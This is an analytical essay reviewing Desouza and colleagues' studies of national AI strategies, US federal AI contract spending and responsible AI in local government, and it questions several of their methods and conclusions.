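*Local government 2035*, which Desouza, David Swindell and four colleagues published in May 2015, gave AI its own section alongside drones, self-driving cars and online services such as Uber. This was nearly three years before Desouza's first IBM guide to AI. Swindell directed a centre for urban innovation at ASU, and Kendra Smith, another co-author, was a postdoctoral scholar there. A shorter companion piece of the same title, published by Brookings, also warned that AI could displace workers.

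Desouza and his co-authors were mainly concerned about money. If machines replace workers, a city collects less tax and spends more on helping people without jobs. Cities would also lose revenue from fines, because self-driving cars would obey the law. Los Angeles had just collected $161 million in a year from parking violations. But AI could help a city schedule repairs, send staff where residents need them and answer questions. Desouza and his co-authors thought police might one day calculate how likely a person was to commit a crime and step in beforehand, but only after governments had resolved the ethical and privacy problems.

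The report relied mostly on news stories and other people's forecasts, including an Oxford estimate that computers could take over about 47 per cent of American jobs within 20 years. That estimate covers jobs susceptible to automation, not how many people will lose them. The report is more useful as a list of questions for city leaders than as a prediction.

### What 34 governments put in their plans

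A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, using and governing AI. According to *Building an AI World* (2018), a report by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Canada became the first country to release and implement one in March 2017, and 17 more governments had released strategies by the end of 2018.

For *National strategic artificial intelligence plans*, Fatima, Desouza and Dawson (2020) carried out a content analysis of 34 plans, recording which topics each one covered. Samar Fatima was a doctoral student at QUT, and Gregory Dawson later co-wrote the IBM report on public trust. The three researchers summarised their results for a general audience in Brookings' *How different countries view artificial intelligence*. Global Government Forum covered that summary in June 2020 in *National AI strategies more “aspirational than practical”, report finds*.

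The plans totaled more than 1,700 pages, or about 50 pages each. Governments most often expected AI to transform health care, technology, agriculture and manufacturing, and the topics they discussed most were data, training and governance. Italy's plan covered the most topics, followed by those of France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States. The team warned that this ranking does not measure how well a plan covers its topics.

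They mainly criticized the plans for being "far more aspirational than practical". Most governments did not specify who would do the work, by when, or how anyone would measure success. None had a strategy for telling the public about the plan beyond posting it online. The plans also left out how AI would affect public finances, including the income from speeding tickets that Desouza had worried about in 2015.

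This is a fair criticism of the plans, but less clearly of the governments, which may have worked out the missing details elsewhere. A finance ministry may set the money aside in its budget, and a department may keep its deadlines in an internal work programme. The team itself reports that Canada's government allocated $125 million.

### Do governments mean what they publish?

The team examined this problem in Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, using signalling theory, which covers situations where one side knows more than the other. For example, a used-car seller may call a car reliable but refuse to give a warranty, and a sensible buyer will give more weight to the refusal. The team asked whether each government had stated a goal deliberately and whether conditions in the country supported it.

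Goals for AI research and data did well on both counts. Democratic governments also deliberately promised to use AI in public services, but the team did not find the conditions to support that promise. The team concluded that improving citizens' lives was probably not the real motive.

Evidence about a country's resources can show that a goal in its AI plan is unrealistic, but not that the goal is insincere, because a government that lacks the conditions for better services may have written its plan to create them. *Interpreting national artificial intelligence plans* (Fatima, Desouza and colleagues, 2022) examines a narrower question that such evidence can answer: whether each country has the resources to carry out its strategy.

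### Do similar countries write similar plans?

In 2023 the team compared the same 34 countries by culture in *WEIRD AI*, published by Brookings. The team rated each country high or low on five traits: Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. A country counted as educated, for example, if its people averaged at least 12 years of schooling. The Harvard professor Joseph Henrich introduced the label WEIRD in 2010.

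The team then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. It might show, for instance, that countries tend to have detailed data plans when they are democratic but not rich, even if neither condition matters much by itself.

Fifteen countries were high on all five conditions, but they had less in common than the team expected and did not share an approach to data. Australia, Britain and the United States had strong plans for managing data, while Canada, Germany and Sweden did not. The team thought that governments were still working out what to do and that the WEIRD countries' plans would converge over time.

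It also drew a much bolder conclusion, that the East was almost exclusively building up research while the West was almost exclusively building guardrails. Its own results don't support this. The non-Western countries did tend to plan less for governance and education, but all 15 WEIRD countries were in a group with highly developed plans for research, as were Czechia, Estonia, Lithuania and Poland.

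### The cluster analysis

That December, in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) instead grouped the countries by the content of their plans. James Denford is a management professor at the Royal Military College of Canada. Cluster analysis sorts cases into groups whose members resemble one another on chosen attributes. The team sorted the countries into high, medium and low groups on each of six attributes. The table gives examples from each group.

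| Attribute | What the team looked for | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Data sharing, privacy and security | China, India, Japan, Spain, US | Belgium, Finland, Mexico, UK | Austria, Canada, Sweden, UAE |
| Algorithmic management | Ethics, bias, transparency and trust | Australia, India, Russia, US | Estonia, Qatar, Spain | Austria, Canada, China |
| AI governance | Regulation, security, inequality and other risks | China, Germany, Russia, UK, US | Australia, Poland, Sweden | Austria, Canada, Japan |
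| Capacity development | Sources of skills and research, such as universities | India, Mexico, US | Australia, China, Poland | Canada, Russia, Singapore |
| Industries | Target industries, such as manufacturing | China, Spain, US | Australia, India, Russia | Canada, Mexico, Sweden |
| Public services | Target services, such as transport | Australia, Spain, US | – | Canada |

For algorithmic management, the team first recorded whether each country's plan discussed ethics, bias, transparency and trust. The analysis produced three typical profiles: high, which covers all four topics; medium, which covers only bias and transparency; and low, which covers none. The team then measured how close each plan was to each profile and assigned the country to the nearest one.

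A coder's small judgements can change a country's rating. If a government discusses bias and transparency at length but gives ethics and trust one vague sentence each, a coder who counts those sentences would rate the country high, and one who ignores them would rate it medium. How deeply a plan covers a topic doesn't affect the rating. A government that wrote a whole chapter on ethics and skipped the other three topics would probably be rated low, because its plan would differ from the low profile on only one topic.

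The United States was the only country to rate high on all six attributes, and Canada was the only one to rate low on all six. Only three pairs of countries had identical ratings: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. However, six attributes with three possible ratings each allow 729 combinations, so even countries with similar plans would rarely match exactly.

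Denford and his co-authors compare the American plan to a restaurant with the most complete menu, where not every dish is equally good, and add that trying to do everything may distract a government from its priorities. But they describe Canada as lagging, and suggest that countries with low ratings for data management are less mature in AI. This is an odd description of the country that had the first national strategy and where researchers did much of the early work on deep learning, the basis of today's AI. Canada's plan concentrated on research, and any such plan will get a low rating under a method that favors breadth.

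Some ratings also changed between the two 2023 articles, although the team says it used the same three attributes for data, algorithms and governance. China and Japan were in groups with poorly developed data management in the WEIRD article, but both rated high in the December article. Russia went from low to high on both algorithms and governance. Qualitative comparative analysis can tolerate a few exceptions within a group, which may explain part of this. Neither article reports the usual safeguard of having two people code the same plans separately and measuring how often they agree.

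The authors treated some ratings with caution. They were surprised to find Russia in the high group for algorithms, and suggested that some countries with strong governance plans might not intend to follow them fully. They also compared their groups with the Global AI Index, which ranks countries on 111 indicators in areas such as talent, research and investment. Countries whose plans resembled the low profile for public services tended to do worse on research, development, government strategy and commercial activity. The authors concluded that governments need to lead by adopting AI themselves.

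This is weak evidence for that advice. Rich countries may simply have more money for both public services and research. The index is also partly based on national strategies, so the two measures partly overlap. And with six attributes, three profiles and seven parts of the index, the team could have tested 126 correlations. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about six would look significant by chance, and the article describes eight.

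### Following the money

Contracts are better evidence than strategy documents of what a government does. Since 2022, Desouza and his colleagues have published three studies of US federal spending on AI, using contracts collected by the data company Leadership Connect. They included any contract with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in its description.

The first, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, found a market of small suppliers, most with a single contract. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) reported a surge in defence contracts, and *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reported a much larger one. The table uses the 2024 study's figures for the first period. "Obligated" money is what the government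 has committed so far, and "potential" value is the most it could spend under the contracts.

| Contracts awarded | Number | Obligated | Potential | Defense Department's share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years to August 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| Year to August 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

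Spending has clearly risen, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Denford and colleagues report that obligated money grew by 966 per cent between the last two periods. By the dates in the 2024 article, the last period is about two and a half times as long as the one before, so the monthly rate grew roughly fourfold. The 2026 article gives a longer second period, and by its dates the rate grew about sevenfold. The article also puts growth in the Defense Department's potential contracts at 1,605 per cent, but its dollar figures imply about 2,000 per cent.

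Potential value is an even less reliable guide to spending. Larson and colleagues counted 226 new contracts with a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million each, none of which had any money obligated yet. Their ceilings total about $4.1 billion, about 90 per cent of that year's potential value.

Searching for "AI" may also have caught unrelated contracts through company names, since the suppliers with the most contracts in the 2022 study were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. The search would also miss a contract for image recognition software, for example, if the description didn't use the term.

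Even so, these problems can't explain why the figures are so heavily weighted towards defence. The figures also show how much a strategy can leave out. In the cluster analysis, no government listed defence among its target industries, although those with the broadest plans, including the United States, did list it as a public service. The American plan presents defence as one purpose among many, but defence dominates the country's AI contracts. Contracts also leave out some of what a government does, because salaried officials usually write the rules for AI.

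In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a commentary on IBM's website, Dawson, Denford and Desouza ask how civilian agencies can build their own skills with so small a share of the money. The commentary is more generous to the government than the Brookings article, in which they wrote that they could not tell how much federal money went to data centres. In the commentary, they count the government's infrastructure goal as "supported", mainly because the country has many data centres and demand is growing.

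The American strategy has also changed. In July 2025 the Trump administration released an AI Action Plan that emphasises deregulation, infrastructure and global dominance, so the all-high rating of 2023 describes an earlier policy. Other governments have also revised their strategies, and some of the plans in the comparison, such as India's and France's, date from 2018. The ratings are now best read as a record of the first round of plans.

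Newer comparisons can cover more documents. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, used software to analyse 213 documents from 54 countries, including ministry and commission reports as well as national plans. This approach relies less on one document per country and applies the same rule to every text, but it still analyses only what governments write.

### Responsible AI in local government

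Desouza returned to studying cities in his other large project, QUT's *Responsible Urban Innovation with AI Systems for Local Governments*. Tan Yigitcanlar, a QUT professor, leads the project, and Desouza is one of its seven chief investigators. The others work at Arizona State, Salamanca, King Abdulaziz and Hong Kong Shue Yan universities. The Australian Research Council's *Responsible Urban Innovation with Local Government Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a grant of A$499,630 from December 2022 to November 2025. QUT lists 2026 as the project's end date, so it has probably run past its original one.

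The researchers aim to write guidelines that Australian councils can follow when they adopt AI. They began with a conceptual framework, which Yigitcanlar, Corchado and colleagues, including Desouza, published in *Responsible Urban Innovation with Local Government Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The framework has three parts: technology, policy and community. The community part includes residents' trust in their council, a subject that Desouza and Dawson also covered in their 2023 report for the IBM Center.

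The researchers are also working with local governments in Australia, the United States, Spain, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. In *Local governments are using AI without clear rules or policies*, an article in The Conversation, members of the team said they hoped to finish a set of guiding principles by the end of 2025. These places are governed very differently, so principles that suit all of them may have to be quite general.

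IDM's *Local governments are using AI more and more* describes a study that probably comes from this project. The researchers analysed policies, surveyed residents and interviewed local government staff. They found that the public expects responsible AI, but that expectations differ from place to place. The surveys and interviews avoid the main weakness of the national comparisons, because staff can explain how they actually use a system and residents can say whether they accept it.

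The article also describes a London council where an AI tool cut the time that social workers spend on case notes and assessments by up to 60 per cent. The council kept privacy safeguards, consent and human review. Since 60 per cent was the maximum, the typical saving was probably smaller, and a council would also want to know whether the notes were as accurate as before.
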